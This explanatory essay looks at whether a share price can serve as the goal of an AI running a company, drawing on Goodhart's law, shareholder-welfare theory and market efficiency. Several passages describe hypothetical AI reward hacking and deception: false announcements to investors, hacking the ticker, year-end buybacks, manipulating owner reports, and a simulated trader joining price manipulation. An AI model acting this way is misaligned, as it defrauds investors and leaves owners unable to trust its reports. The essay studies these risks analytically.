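# Share prices and other market signals as goals for AI systems, and the risk of manipulation

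## The idea of using a share price as an AI's goal

Suppose a publicly traded pump maker puts an AI system in charge of the company. The AI sets prices, hires staff, borrows money, decides which factories to build and writes announcements to investors. The owners give it one goal, to raise the share price. They have sensible reasons for choosing it. Anyone can look up the price, it changes throughout the day, and the traders who set it are risking their own money. But the price can also rise for reasons that don't benefit the owners, and a system that is good at finding ways to raise it will find those too.

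AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In alignment terms, the owners are the principal, the people the AI acts for. The share price is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure.

### What the price measures

A share is a slice of ownership in a company. The pump maker has 100 million of them. Its share price (P) is the $20 that the latest buyer paid for one, so its market value, the price times the number of shares, is $2 billion. As the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1999) explains, an owner can make money if the price rises or if the company pays out part of its profits as a dividend. If the company goes bankrupt, ordinary shareholders are paid last, after bondholders and preferred shareholders, and get whatever is left, according to the investor guide *Stocks*.

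SEC disclosure rules define total shareholder return as the dividends over a period, assuming that holders reinvest them, plus the change in share price, all divided by the price at the start. If the pump maker begins the year at $20, pays $1.60 a share in dividends at the end of it and finishes at $22.40, the return is (1.60 + 2.40) / 20, or 20%. The dividends matter because cash that has left the company no longer supports its share price, so an AI told to raise the price alone would have a reason never to pay any. It could also merge every ten shares into one, which multiplies the price by ten and changes nothing else. A goal of total return, adjusted for such mergers, closes both loopholes, but harder problems remain.

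Fundamental value (V) is the present value of the cash a company will pay its owners. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013), gives the standard account: an asset is worth the payments that investors expect from it, with distant payments counting for less than near ones. In symbols,

V = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

where D₁ is the payment expected next year, D₂ the payment expected the year after, and r the yearly discount rate. If investors expect the pump maker to pay $1.60 a share every year for ever, and r is 8%, then V is 1.60 / 0.08 = $20 a share. At 6% the same payments are worth about $26.67. Nobody observes V. It depends on events decades away and on a discount rate about which competent analysts differ, and here a disagreement of two percentage points moves the answer by a third.

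### Why owners might choose it anyway

The pump maker's owners would struggle to write down everything they want. They would like income, growth, no scandals and no poisoned river, but none of them has thought through the trade-offs. Partial instructions can go badly wrong. In Emory University's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, the finance professor Wei Jiang retells the story of researchers who asked an AI to design a railway with the lowest risk of collisions, and its solution was to stop all the trains. A share price at least reflects anything that investors expect to affect the company's future payments, even if the owners forgot to list it.

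Another reason to use a share price is that business results take time to appear. A new pump design may take five years to make or lose money, and by then its effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened. Delay is a problem even in simulated companies, which run much faster. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had AI agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Mistakes surfaced late, through departing customers and a damaged reputation, and the agents could never observe customer satisfaction directly. A share price can respond on the day a company announces a new design. The Royal Swedish Academy describes studies of stock prices around company news, in which the price jumped at once and then moved with no clear trend. It considers such studies useful for evaluating performance because they estimate how investors assess an action. The price combines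 many people's forecasts into one number, and forecasters who are wrong lose money. The number's accuracy depends on how efficient the market is, meaning how fully its prices reflect the available information.

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a broader argument for rewards of this kind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They observe that language models have mostly learned from human judgements of their outputs, which people make before seeing any consequences. A system trained that way cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose "grounded" rewards, taken from measured results in the world, and give more than twenty examples, including profit, sales and "stocks". They make no separate case for stock prices, though, and a stock price, unlike a resting heart rate and most of the other entries, depends on what people believe about it.

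### The chain from the owners to the price

Write W for owner welfare, how well off the owners are by their own lights, including what they care about besides money. The case for the price as a goal then rests on a chain:

W → V → P

Using a share price as an AI's goal treats the price as a proxy for the company's fundamental value, and that value as a proxy for its owners' welfare. This assumes that a more valuable company leaves its owners better off, which requires, among other things, that they agree on what counts as value. An owner who lives downstream of the company's factory may disagree with the others because of its pollution. It also assumes that investors know enough, and can trade freely enough, to keep the price close to the fundamental value.

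Even if both arrows held for every company run in the ordinary way, the AI would have a second way to reach its goal. Let P = V + e, where P is the share price, V is the company's underlying value, and e is the error in the price. The AI can raise P by raising V, or by raising e without changing V.

Suppose a company run by an AI can spend $50 million, or 50 cents a share, on a better pump that will bring in 90 cents a share. The company's value rises by 40 cents a share, but investors are sceptical and the share price rises by only 20. Alternatively, it can spend $5 million falsely persuading investors that large orders are on the way. Its value falls by 5 cents a share, but the price rises by a dollar until the truth comes out. If the AI is scored on the price before then, it does better with the second plan. Stuart Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* lists the most literal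 version of this, hacking the stock ticker, among the obvious failures of an AI chief executive trained to maximise stock value.

Jiang imagines a company that uses AI to time purchases of its own shares. The AI saves the company money and raises the share price by trading in patterns that look just like insider trading. It doesn't need to want to cheat to do this, because those trades simply scored best under its constraints.

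### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern found in past data is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Any of the four can stop a share price from reflecting what the owners want.

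Regressional Goodhart means selecting partly for luck. Suppose the owners compare twenty AI systems, each of which ran a similar company last year, and choose the one whose company's shares rose most. Some of that rise reflects good management and some is error in the price, so the chosen system will tend to be worse than its record.

How much worse depends on the shape of the errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case in which value gains and errors both follow a bell curve. Among candidates whose price gain exceeds some high threshold m, the expected gain in value is roughly

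m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the value gains, b the (smaller) variance of the errors, and c their covariance. If a is four times b and the two are unrelated, about 80% of the threshold is real. The correlation between price and value fades among the top candidates, but a higher price still means more value on average, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme mistakes are far more common than a bell curve allows, can be much worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that if the errors have a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors go together with low value, so the expected value falls to its minimum as the threshold rises. Stock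 market bubbles are some reason to worry that errors in share prices are heavy-tailed, but that is an empirical question the mathematics doesn't settle.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves a system outside the conditions in which the proxy was observed to work. Among ordinary pump makers, those that spend a little less on maintenance may well be better run and have higher profits and share prices. An AI that took this pattern to its limit would stop maintenance altogether. Profits and the share price would rise for several quarters, but the machines would be about to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

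In causal Goodhart, someone changes a sign of the goal without changing the goal itself. The Royal Swedish Academy's pamphlet plots average returns around announcements of higher dividends and shows shares jumping when the news arrives. One common explanation is that managers raise dividends when they expect good years ahead. If the pump maker's board notices this pattern and orders the AI to borrow money and raise the dividend, the price may well jump even though the company's prospects haven't changed. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as intervening on an intermediary, a variable that lies between goal and metric in the causal chain. Once somebody sets that variable by hand, the metric no longer carries information about the goal. The board has mistaken a sign of good prospects for their cause and does not intend to fool anyone.

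Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own aims. The standard example, possibly a legend, is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the metric that was constant, or that nobody was watching, when the principal chose the metric. The timing of a company's purchases of its own shares is a good candidate for such a cause. An AI whose reward depends on the closing share price on 31 December could spend the company's cash on those purchases that afternoon.

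The agent can also have a separate aim that didn't come from the owners' instructions. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents value both the firm's profit and a proxy score that the owner doesn't care about, such as one earned by passing an evaluation without doing the work. The owner knows this but cannot enforce how the agent uses its computing capacity. The agent diverts capacity to the score until the expected profit lost on one more unit equals the score gained. The pump maker's owners are in a more awkward position because they chose the score themselves.

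*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticises the fourfold division, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be useful and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections have some force for share prices. Misleading announcements and year-end share purchases are both adversarial, for example, but they call for quite different defences. The division is still useful, because averaging the price over several years helps considerably against luck but much less against an agent that can keep producing errors on purpose.

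### Information, reward and final goal

People who propose "using the share price" may have any of three arrangements in mind, and the danger differs a great deal among them.

The AI can use the share price as information for a decision. For example, if it announces that it will buy a rival and the shares drop 6%, it can take the fall as evidence that the purchase is a mistake. If its goal is something other than the price, it gains nothing by propping the shares up, and doing so would make the price less reliable as evidence. Other people may still try to move the price to sway the decision.

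The price can be a reward, a signal that trainers use to adjust the system's behaviour. The system then pursues whatever goal the training instilled, which may not be the price. Armstrong's main example illustrates this difference. His AI chief executive learns from examples of good and bad decisions paired with the stock-price changes that followed. It then switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. The government bans further production and the company closes for good. As the AI had planned, the shareholders now own the only such bears, which bring them prestige and are excellent companions. P has fallen to zero, but W may have risen. Armstrong designed the example to leave readers unsure whether to approve.

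A share price can also be an AI system's final goal. The system then chooses every action, during and after training, by its predicted effect on the price. Every way of raising the number counts equally, including altering the ticker that displays it.

Silver and Sutton would use signals of this kind only as rewards, and would make the reward correctable. In their sketch, a neural network selects and combines several signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's reported satisfaction adjusts the mixture over time. A reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that powerful future systems may well be reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. It strongly disputes that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such systems follow commands or care about human welfare. For the pump maker, owner feedback would probably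 catch the crude failures. But the owners' satisfaction would become another measure the AI could manipulate, because it writes the reports they read.

### Where the evidence comes from

The pump maker is hypothetical, and the closest real cases are weak examples. The Chinese games firm NetDragon Websoft and the Polish drinks firm Dictador each named an AI as chief executive, but the Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?* describes both appointments as probable publicity stunts. In July 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI was planning to buy a company and give an AI real authority over it, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Its target was to double revenue and did not involve a share price.

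The simulations of AI management use cash as the score. *CEO-Bench* started each agent with $1 million. Only three models finished above that sum in their best runs, and none matched a simple rule-based program. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a simulated start-up with $200,000, and three consistently ended with more than they began with. *CEO Arena* (2026) set AI-run companies against one another in the same market and also tracked their cash. These simulations test competence, and newer models will do better. They contain no investors whose beliefs an agent could influence, so they provide little evidence about manipulation.

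Most of the direct evidence therefore concerns simulated traders and human managers paid in shares. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), for example, a language-model trader received requests to join in pushing a price and went along with them in 55 of 300 replies. It named the misconduct in 21% of the replies in which it declined, but in none of the 55 in which it went along.

Neither the simulated traders nor the human executives closely resemble an AI chief executive. The simulated traders act in markets that researchers built, and they have no business operations to neglect. Human executives run real companies, but they worry about their careers and about legal action. Jiang points out that the usual legal remedies assume an agent with motives that the law can deter or punish.

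## When a higher market value is what the owners want

The pump maker's owners differ in age, income and patience, so it isn't obvious that a single number could be a good goal for all of them. Economists have long argued that the company's value (V) can be, under certain conditions. Their argument concerns only the first arrow of the chain, from the owners' welfare (W) to V, so we can assume for now that the share price measures V accurately.

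### Why the owners' patience doesn't matter

In *The Theory of Interest*, Fisher (1930) imagined a landowner who could use a piece of land for farming, forestry or mining. Farming brings in $450 a year for ever. Forestry brings in nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, and $500 a year from the fifth year on. Mining brings in $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year after that, until the mine runs out after ten years. At an interest rate of 5%, the present values are $9,000 for farming, $8,820 for forestry and $9,110 for mining.

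A landowner who wants a steady income does better with the mine than with the farm. In the first year she spends $455.50 and lends the other $1,544.50 at 5%. She keeps lending whatever the mine yields above $455.50. In the ninth year the yield falls to $400, and from then on she tops up her income from the loan repayments. When the mine is empty, she has $9,110 out on loan, which pays her $455.50 a year for ever, $5.50 more than the farm. A more patient landowner who likes the forest's late income can also choose the mine, lend more at the start, and end up with $516 a year instead of the forest's $500.

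The choice therefore splits into two steps, which Parks and Zivot set out in their lecture slides. The first is to choose the investment that maximises wealth, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and the second is to choose when to spend the money. Economists call this the Fisher separation theorem. The pump maker's owners may disagree about when they want cash, but they should all want the company to pick the plan with the highest present value, because each can rearrange the timing by borrowing, lending or selling shares. An AI running the company would not need to know how patient each owner is.

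Fisher assumed that everyone foresees the incomes perfectly and can borrow or lend any amount at the same rate. He called the second assumption "a violent one". Someone whose whole fortune is a young forest, and who cannot borrow against it, may have to give up some of the land to get food. Which plan is best also depends on the interest rate. The farm is worth the most at 4.5% ($10,000), and the forest is worth the most at 4% ($11,300). So two owners of the pump maker may rank the same plans differently if one can borrow at 4% and the other only at 15%, and they cannot sell their shares at a fair price.

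### When shareholders agree

Real plans are risky, and later economists asked when the shareholders of a risky company would all back the same plan. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, describe the ideal case in which they would. The company is too small to affect any price, markets exist for every relevant risk, and market prices cover all the company's effects on other people. Raising the company's value then makes its shareholders richer and changes nothing else for them or anyone else, so all of them favour it, including those who care about other people.

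Suppose first that the company can change prices. The pump maker is the only supplier of irrigation pumps, and the AI can add $5 million to profits by charging $100 more for each. A farmer who owns 0.01% of the shares and buys 20 pumps gains $500 as an owner and loses $2,000 as a customer. Grossman and Stiglitz (1977), in *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm*, describe a sole carmaker that can make only blue cars or only pink ones. Blue cars bring in more money, but a shareholder who badly wants a pink car may vote for pink. More wealth makes an owner better off if prices stay the same, but the company's own plan can change them. Zierhut and Hara (2025), in *Shareholder Unanimity*, trace a good deal of confusion in the older literature to economists too often forgetting this.

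Suppose next that markets don't cover every risk. Some farmers hold the pump maker's shares because pump sales rise in droughts, when their crops fail. The AI considers switching the company to swimming-pool pumps, which would raise the share price by a dollar. If other investments pay out in droughts, the farmers can sell their shares, buy those instead and keep the difference. If nothing else does, they lose a kind of insurance they can't replace, and they may reasonably prefer the less valuable company.

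This can't happen under what economists call "spanning", where investors can reproduce the payoffs of any plan the company might choose by combining assets that already trade. Zierhut and Hara point out that without spanning, "maximise profit" isn't a well-defined instruction. The market prices the plan the company has adopted, but a plan whose payoffs nobody can yet buy has no definite market price.

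Economists disagree about how much these two failures matter. Hart and Zingales consider them minor. They rely on Hart's 1979 result that in a large economy, many investors will want any unusual payoff that one investor wants, and will bid up the share until the special benefit disappears. Zierhut and Hara are less reassured because the result requires assumptions that are hard to justify from the basic facts of an economy, including that every production plan leads to only one possible set of market prices. Hart and Zingales know of no shareholders who campaigned for lower prices because they buy the product, but this is weak evidence for their view, since most shareholders own too little of any company to bother campaigning.

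Grossman and Stiglitz thought they had found a real case of owners who don't want value maximised. A closed-end fund is a company whose only business is holding other companies' shares, and nearly all such funds traded for substantially less than their holdings were worth. The managers could have sold everything and handed out the cash to close this gap. Because they didn't, Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that the shareholders don't want them to. A simpler explanation may be that the managers kept the funds going because they would otherwise have lost their jobs.

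### Harm at the owners' other companies

The remaining condition is that the company affects its owners only through its shares. Suppose a pump maker's AI finds a cheaper solvent for cleaning parts. The solvent adds $10 million to the pump maker's value, but the waste runs downstream and costs a brewery and a fish cannery a total of $15 million. Each investor holds the same percentage of all three companies. An investor with 0.1% of each gains $10,000 on the pump maker and loses $15,000 on the other two, so she is $5,000 worse off.

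An AI that is trying to raise the pump maker's share price will use the solvent, even though every owner would tell it not to. The owners have no disagreement to settle by vote or compromise, because the price of one company is the wrong measure for all of them. If their holdings differed, they would disagree. An investor with a fraction s of the pump maker and a fraction t of the other two gains from the solvent only if 10s is greater than 15t, which means t is less than two-thirds of s.

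Hart and Zingales discuss Costco, the American retailer, which profits from using antibiotics to raise chickens. Some of its shareholders may object because the resulting drug-resistant infections reduce the profits of other companies in their portfolios. The example is realistic because many people now hold shares in hundreds of companies through index funds.

The obvious fix is to score the AI on the owners' whole portfolio. It would then reject the solvent, but it would also have a reason to compete less hard against any rival that the owners hold. Vravosinos, in *Corporate control under common ownership*, observes that a manager who serves such owners will not maximise her own firm's profit. Customers may pay higher prices as a result. Hart and Zingales report a 2018 study that found US air fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if airlines had no shareholders in common.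 A later study attributed the pattern to changes in the airlines' market shares, and the question is still open. This evidence all comes from companies with human managers.

### Friedman's case for profit

Some harm falls on people who own no shares, and owners may care about that too. *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) makes the best-known argument for ignoring such harm when running a company. It says that an executive is the owners' employee and should run the business as they desire, which Friedman took to mean, in general, making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) takes this passage as its starting point.

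Friedman did not assume that owners are selfish. If they want to support a conservation charity, the company can pay them a larger dividend and each can donate as much as she likes. As in Fisher's argument, the company makes the money and the owners then use it as they like. Friedman left pollution and similar harms to government. If the pump maker had to pay a tax equal to the damage its solvent did, and the money went to those it harmed, a plan that raised its value after tax would again benefit the owners without leaving anyone worse off.

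Chicago Booth Review's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* (2017) explains that Friedman also saw the blunt goal of profit as protection against executives who would spend the owners' money on their own causes. Owners have much the same reason to be wary of giving an AI a vague instruction to do good.

Friedman's rule, in the 1962 version that Elrick and Thies quote, is that a business should increase its profits through open competition "without deception or fraud". Owners who tell an AI only to raise the share price leave out the limits on how it may do so.

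### Harm that owners cannot undo

Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that companies should serve their shareholders, and they accept his argument about charity. But they object that shareholders often cannot undo a company's harm separately, or can do so only at great cost. A Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings could spend her dividends on gun control, but that may achieve less than if Walmart had never sold high-capacity magazines. Friedman's separation requires owners to have access to a project that reverses whatever the company did, and for an oil well such a project may not exist.

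Their 2017 model makes the gap between welfare and market value precise. A company can use a dirty method that earns $150 and does $60 of damage to outsiders, or a clean one that earns $100 and does none. Counting everyone, the clean method is better by $10. Each shareholder puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on damage for which she feels responsible. In a vote she chooses the clean method if

100 > 150 − 60λ

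which means that λ must exceed 5/6. She has to care about strangers' losses almost as much as her own. If the damage were $50 or less, no shareholder would vote for the clean method, however kind she was, because it would be cheaper to let the company pollute and compensate the victims.

The model also assumes that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. A shareholder who would vote against the dirty method will still pay full price for shares in a company that has already chosen it. The company is therefore worth $150 on the market if it is dirty and $100 if it is clean. An AI told to maximise market value would choose the dirty method even if every shareholder would vote for the clean one, and no one could tell from the share price that this was a mistake.

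Hart and Zingales think it too optimistic to assume that investors with a conscience will avoid shares in harmful companies and so push the price down. Many people with social concerns hold tobacco shares, and if enough of them sold, less scrupulous investors would buy the shares for their higher yield and bring the price back up.

Takeovers make this problem worse. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the clean company and announces that anyone who refuses will get $110 once he has control. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will almost certainly not change the outcome, so she takes the $120. The bid succeeds even though most shareholders would have voted against it. The bidder then switches to the dirty method and makes $30. A bidder with a conscience who bought the dirty company for $150 and cleaned it up would lose $50. Hart and Zingales call this one-way pressure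 "amoral drift". They add that court decisions and companies' own defences have made such bids much harder in the United States.

This is why they propose votes. Voting lets shareholders choose between policies, which buying a share never does, and makes them feel responsible for the choice. If the clean method wins, every owner bears part of the cost, so nobody can leave it to others. If the shareholders care only about money, they will vote for profit, as Friedman wanted. Votes also partly address his worry about executives, because the shareholders choose the cause.

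The result of such a vote depends heavily on how responsible small shareholders feel. In their 2022 paper, Hart and Zingales suppose that giving up antibiotics would cost Costco 120 and benefit the public by 180. With three equal shareholders, each would lose 40 while everyone else gained 100 on balance, so she votes to stop if her λ is above 2/5. With a hundred shareholders, each loses only 1.2, and a λ of about 0.02 is enough. But in the 2017 model, a shareholder takes responsibility only for her own proportion of the damage, so on the same figures she would need a λ above 2/3, however many shareholders there were. The claim that votes by small shareholders will lead to the best result for society depends on the 2022 paper's assumption that each shareholder considers the full effect on everyone else.

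Evidence about what shareholders want is thin. Hart and Zingales note that in 2021, 81% of shareholders in the chemical company DuPont backed a proposal for it to report its plastic pollution, and 95% at the restaurant chain Wendy's backed one asking for evidence that its suppliers were protecting workers' rights. But these proposals asked only for information, which costs companies little to provide, and fund managers vote most people's shares for them. A study they cite offers more telling evidence, finding that privately held companies curb pollution more than listed ones do. This fits the idea that owners with real control give up some profit for other things, although private owners may differ from public shareholders in many other ways.

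Hart and Zingales concede that voting can combine people's wishes badly, and that if shareholders' social views differ enough, maximising market value might be the best practical compromise. A majority vote also does not reflect how strongly each side feels.

Other critics think that both sides of this argument give shareholders too much weight. *Shareholder wealth maximization and social welfare* tests Friedman's position by a utilitarian standard, finds only a weak link between shareholders' wealth and the good of society, and favours a goal that includes the company's other stakeholders. Mejia and Bonaldi (2025), in *Maximizing shareholder welfare*, criticise the ethical assumptions behind Hart and Zingales's proposal and set out principles that any goal centred on shareholders must meet to be legitimate. People who live by the river and own no shares have no vote on the solvent, and their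 losses count only as far as the voters care about them. So even if W could be measured perfectly, we would still not know whether an AI ought to maximise it.

### What a trade reveals

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. A share price is a poor measure of what the owners want, though it can look like a continuous record of their preferences.

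Suppose a million of the pump maker's 100 million shares change hands today, the last at $20. The buyer of that share preferred it to $20, and the seller preferred the money. The other owners have shown at most that they would rather not sell at that price, and many weren't paying attention. The price reflects the preferences of marginal investors, who would have acted differently if the price had been slightly different. Grossman and Stiglitz make the same point about takeovers, noting that market value is the value to the marginal purchaser, so anyone who tried to buy a majority of the shares would probably have to pay more than the current price.

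Suppose the farmers who use their shares as drought insurance hold 40 million shares, each worth $30 to them, and have no spare money to buy more. The switch to swimming-pool pumps makes a share worth $1 more to the investors who hold the other 60 million, and $5 less to the farmers. The price rises from $20 to $21. The farmers still value their shares at $25, so they don't sell, and the price doesn't reflect their loss. Market value rises by $100 million, but the owners as a group are $140 million worse off, because the other investors gain $60 million and the farmers lose $200 million.

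Even people who do trade reveal less about what they want than it seems. One seller may think the company will fail and another may need a deposit for a house, but the price doesn't show the difference. Most Americans with money in shares no longer make these decisions themselves. When Friedman wrote, households owned 80% of listed shares in the United States. According to Hart and Zingales, the figure was 27% by the time of their 2017 paper, and institutions held 60%. Many of the managers who trade for those institutions believe they have a legal duty to consider only financial returns, so a saver's other concerns may never affect their trades.

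### Owners who will sell and owners who disagree

People often say that shareholders have "different time horizons" when they mean that they expect different things to happen. The two problems are separate, and Grossman and Stiglitz offer a way to see the first one clearly. Leaving aside the cost of any new investment, a change of plan benefits an owner by

(s₀ − s₁) × ΔP + s₁ × Δv

where s₀ is the number of shares she has now, s₁ the number she will keep, ΔP the change in the share price, and Δv what the change in each share's future payments is worth to her. If Δv equals ΔP for everyone, the expression comes to s₀ × ΔP. All the present owners then want the higher price, whether they plan to sell tomorrow or in thirty years, which is Fisher's result again. If the two differ, an owner who is about to sell everything cares only about the price, and one who will never sell cares only about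 the payments.

The same arithmetic applies to the false rumour of large orders, which raised the pump maker's price by a dollar and lowered its value by 5 cents a share. An owner who sells 1,000 shares before the truth comes out gains $1,000, while one who keeps 1,000 shares loses $50. The buyer of the first owner's shares overpaid by $1,000 and also bears the $50 fall in their value, for a total loss of $1,050. The buyer is now an owner too. Zierhut and Hara therefore distinguish original shareholders from final ones, since a manager cannot always serve both. Seller and buyer together have lost $50, the fall in value of those shares, so the deception has helped some owners only by taking money from others.

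Owners can also disagree because they hold different beliefs. Two owners might both plan to hold their shares for twenty years and want the company to be as valuable as possible, but one expects a new pump costing 50 cents a share to bring in 90 cents, and the other expects 30. Neither borrowing and lending nor a longer horizon will settle this disagreement. Zierhut and Hara quote Hart's 1979 warning that shareholders may all want the highest market value and still disagree about which plan will produce it. Hart thought such disputes were more likely where spanning fails, because people then have to guess prices they could otherwise look up.

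The pessimist can sell to the optimist, but that changes who the owners are without showing which of the two was right. An AI told to raise V has to decide whose forecast to believe, while one told to raise P will go by the forecasts of whoever is trading at the time, even if none of the original owners share them.

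## How well a share price tracks what a company is worth

Even if all the pump maker's owners want the company's value (V) to rise, they can't look up V the way they can look up the share price (P). Whether P is a good enough substitute depends on how far it differs from V, how long the differences last, and who can predict them.

### What economists mean by "efficient"

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. He distinguished three forms of this claim, which differ in the information they cover. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices, so nobody can profit by studying price charts. In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information, including annual reports and company announcements. In the strong form, they also reflect what only a few people know, such as a company's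 unpublished sales figures.

The semi-strong claim can be written as

P = E[V | public information]

The right-hand side is the average of the company's possible values, weighted by how likely each is given public information. Cochrane and Moskowitz describe today's version of the theory similarly in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, with price equal to the expected discounted payoff.

An efficient share price can still be very wrong. If a pump maker is worth either $10 or $30 a share, and public information makes the two equally likely, the efficient price is $20, which is wrong by $10 either way. Efficiency only requires that nobody can tell from public information whether the price is too high or too low.

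Competition among traders is supposed to make share prices reflect the available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that traders who see a sign of higher future value will buy until the price reflects it. If a pump maker's shares trade at $20 and news of an order adds 50 cents to the value of each, traders will keep buying until the price is about $20.50. Fama called full efficiency an "extreme null hypothesis" that he didn't expect to be literally true. In 1970 he saw no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms of efficiency, and only limited evidence against the strong form.

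It is hard to test how well a share price tracks a company's worth, because the test needs a figure for what the price should have been. Suppose the pump maker's shares, which pay $1.60 a year, trade at $26.67. An analyst who thinks investors should require a return of 8% will call them overpriced by a third, and one who thinks 6% is enough will call the price exactly right. If the shares then return 6% a year, that won't settle the disagreement, because the first analyst will say that buyers overpaid and the second will say that they earned the return they should have required.

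Every test of market efficiency also tests some theory of the returns investors require, so a failed test could mean that the market is inefficient or that the theory is wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. In his second review of the field, *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, Fama (1991) concluded that it will probably remain impossible to infer precisely how efficient markets are.

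### Why some error has to remain

If prices already reflected all information, traders would have no reason to gather any. Grossman and Stiglitz formalized this argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, a risky asset pays θ + ε. Any trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who know θ buy more when it is high, which raises the price, so the others can learn something about θ from the price without paying.

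Suppose the price revealed θ completely. Each informed trader could stop paying for information and do just as well, so all of them would stop. The price would then contain no information, and paying for some would be worthwhile again, so there is no stable outcome.

The market works only because there is noise. In the model, the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a trader who sees a high price can't tell whether others have good news or there is simply less of the asset to buy. Traders pay for information until the advantage of having it just covers the cost. If some traders pay and some don't, the result is

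1 − ρ² = (exp(2ac) − 1) / n

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and θ, a is the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n is 1 and 2ac is 0.1, then ρ² is about 0.89. If information costs twice as much, ρ² falls to about 0.78.

The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula because its effect cancels out. More noise hides information better, which makes the information more profitable to own, so just enough extra traders buy it to offset the noise. This exact cancellation depends on the model's assumptions about risk and bell-curve payoffs, but the conflict between spreading information and rewarding people for finding it is much more general. By 1991 Fama accepted that the extreme version of market efficiency was "surely false". He thought it more sensible to say that prices reflect information up to the point where acting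 on more of it would cost more than it earned.

So the pump maker's share price will contain errors that outsiders can't profitably find and correct. An AI running the company learns many of the facts needed to find these errors just by doing its work.

### Do prices move too much?

Pricing errors that cost more to find than they are worth might be small enough for owners to ignore. But in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, Shiller (1981) argued that the errors in the US stock market as a whole are enormous.

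Robert Shiller took the Standard and Poor's index from 1871 to 1979 and removed inflation and long-run growth. For each year, he worked out what an investor with perfect knowledge of later dividends would have paid, using a constant discount rate. He had to assume a value for 1979 because later dividends were still unknown, but the choice makes almost no difference to the early years.

Call the actual price p and the perfect-foresight price p*. If p is the best possible forecast of p*, the forecast error u = p* − p can't be correlated with p, because investors could otherwise use the correlation to improve the forecast. It follows that

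var(p*) = var(p) + var(u)

and since a variance can't be negative, p should vary no more than p*. In fact p had a standard deviation of 50.1 and p* one of 9.0. For a fixed group of 30 Dow Jones companies from 1928 to 1979, the figures were 355.9 and 26.8. Prices varied between five and thirteen times as much as the theory allowed. Even in the Great Depression, dividends were far below their long-run trend in only four years. Shiller asked readers to imagine a weather forecaster whose forecasts swung about like this while the temperature hardly changed.

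The main objection is that the discount rate isn't constant. If investors require a higher return in bad times, prices will fall further than dividends even if nobody has made a mistake. Shiller anticipated this and calculated that, to explain the Standard and Poor's data, the real rate would have had to range from about −4% to 13.5%, which he thought implausible.

Fama was not persuaded by Shiller's test, which he saw as another way of showing that expected returns change over time, and no help in deciding whether they change for good reasons. By 1991 there was a good deal of evidence that they change. Dividend yields, for example, explained about a quarter of the variation in returns over two to four years. These changes in expected returns were common to shares and bonds and followed business conditions, so Fama leaned towards thinking them rational. But he admitted that someone who believed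 in bubbles could explain the same facts by saying that bubbles spread across markets and follow the business cycle.

Shiller also considered the possibility that investors had reasonably feared a disaster that never happened. He doubted it because nothing in a century of data came close to justifying the price movements, but he conceded that investors couldn't have known how dividends would grow. This weakness is more serious than he suggested, because his measure of uncertainty assumes that dividends always return to a fixed trend, and an investor in 1932 couldn't be sure they would.

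In *Stock Prices, Earnings, and Expected Dividends*, Campbell and Shiller used US data from 1871 to 1986 to look for the best forecast of the present value of future dividends. The best forecast put between two-thirds and three-quarters of the weight on a long average of past earnings and the rest on the current price. If the current price were already the best forecast, the earnings average would have added nothing.

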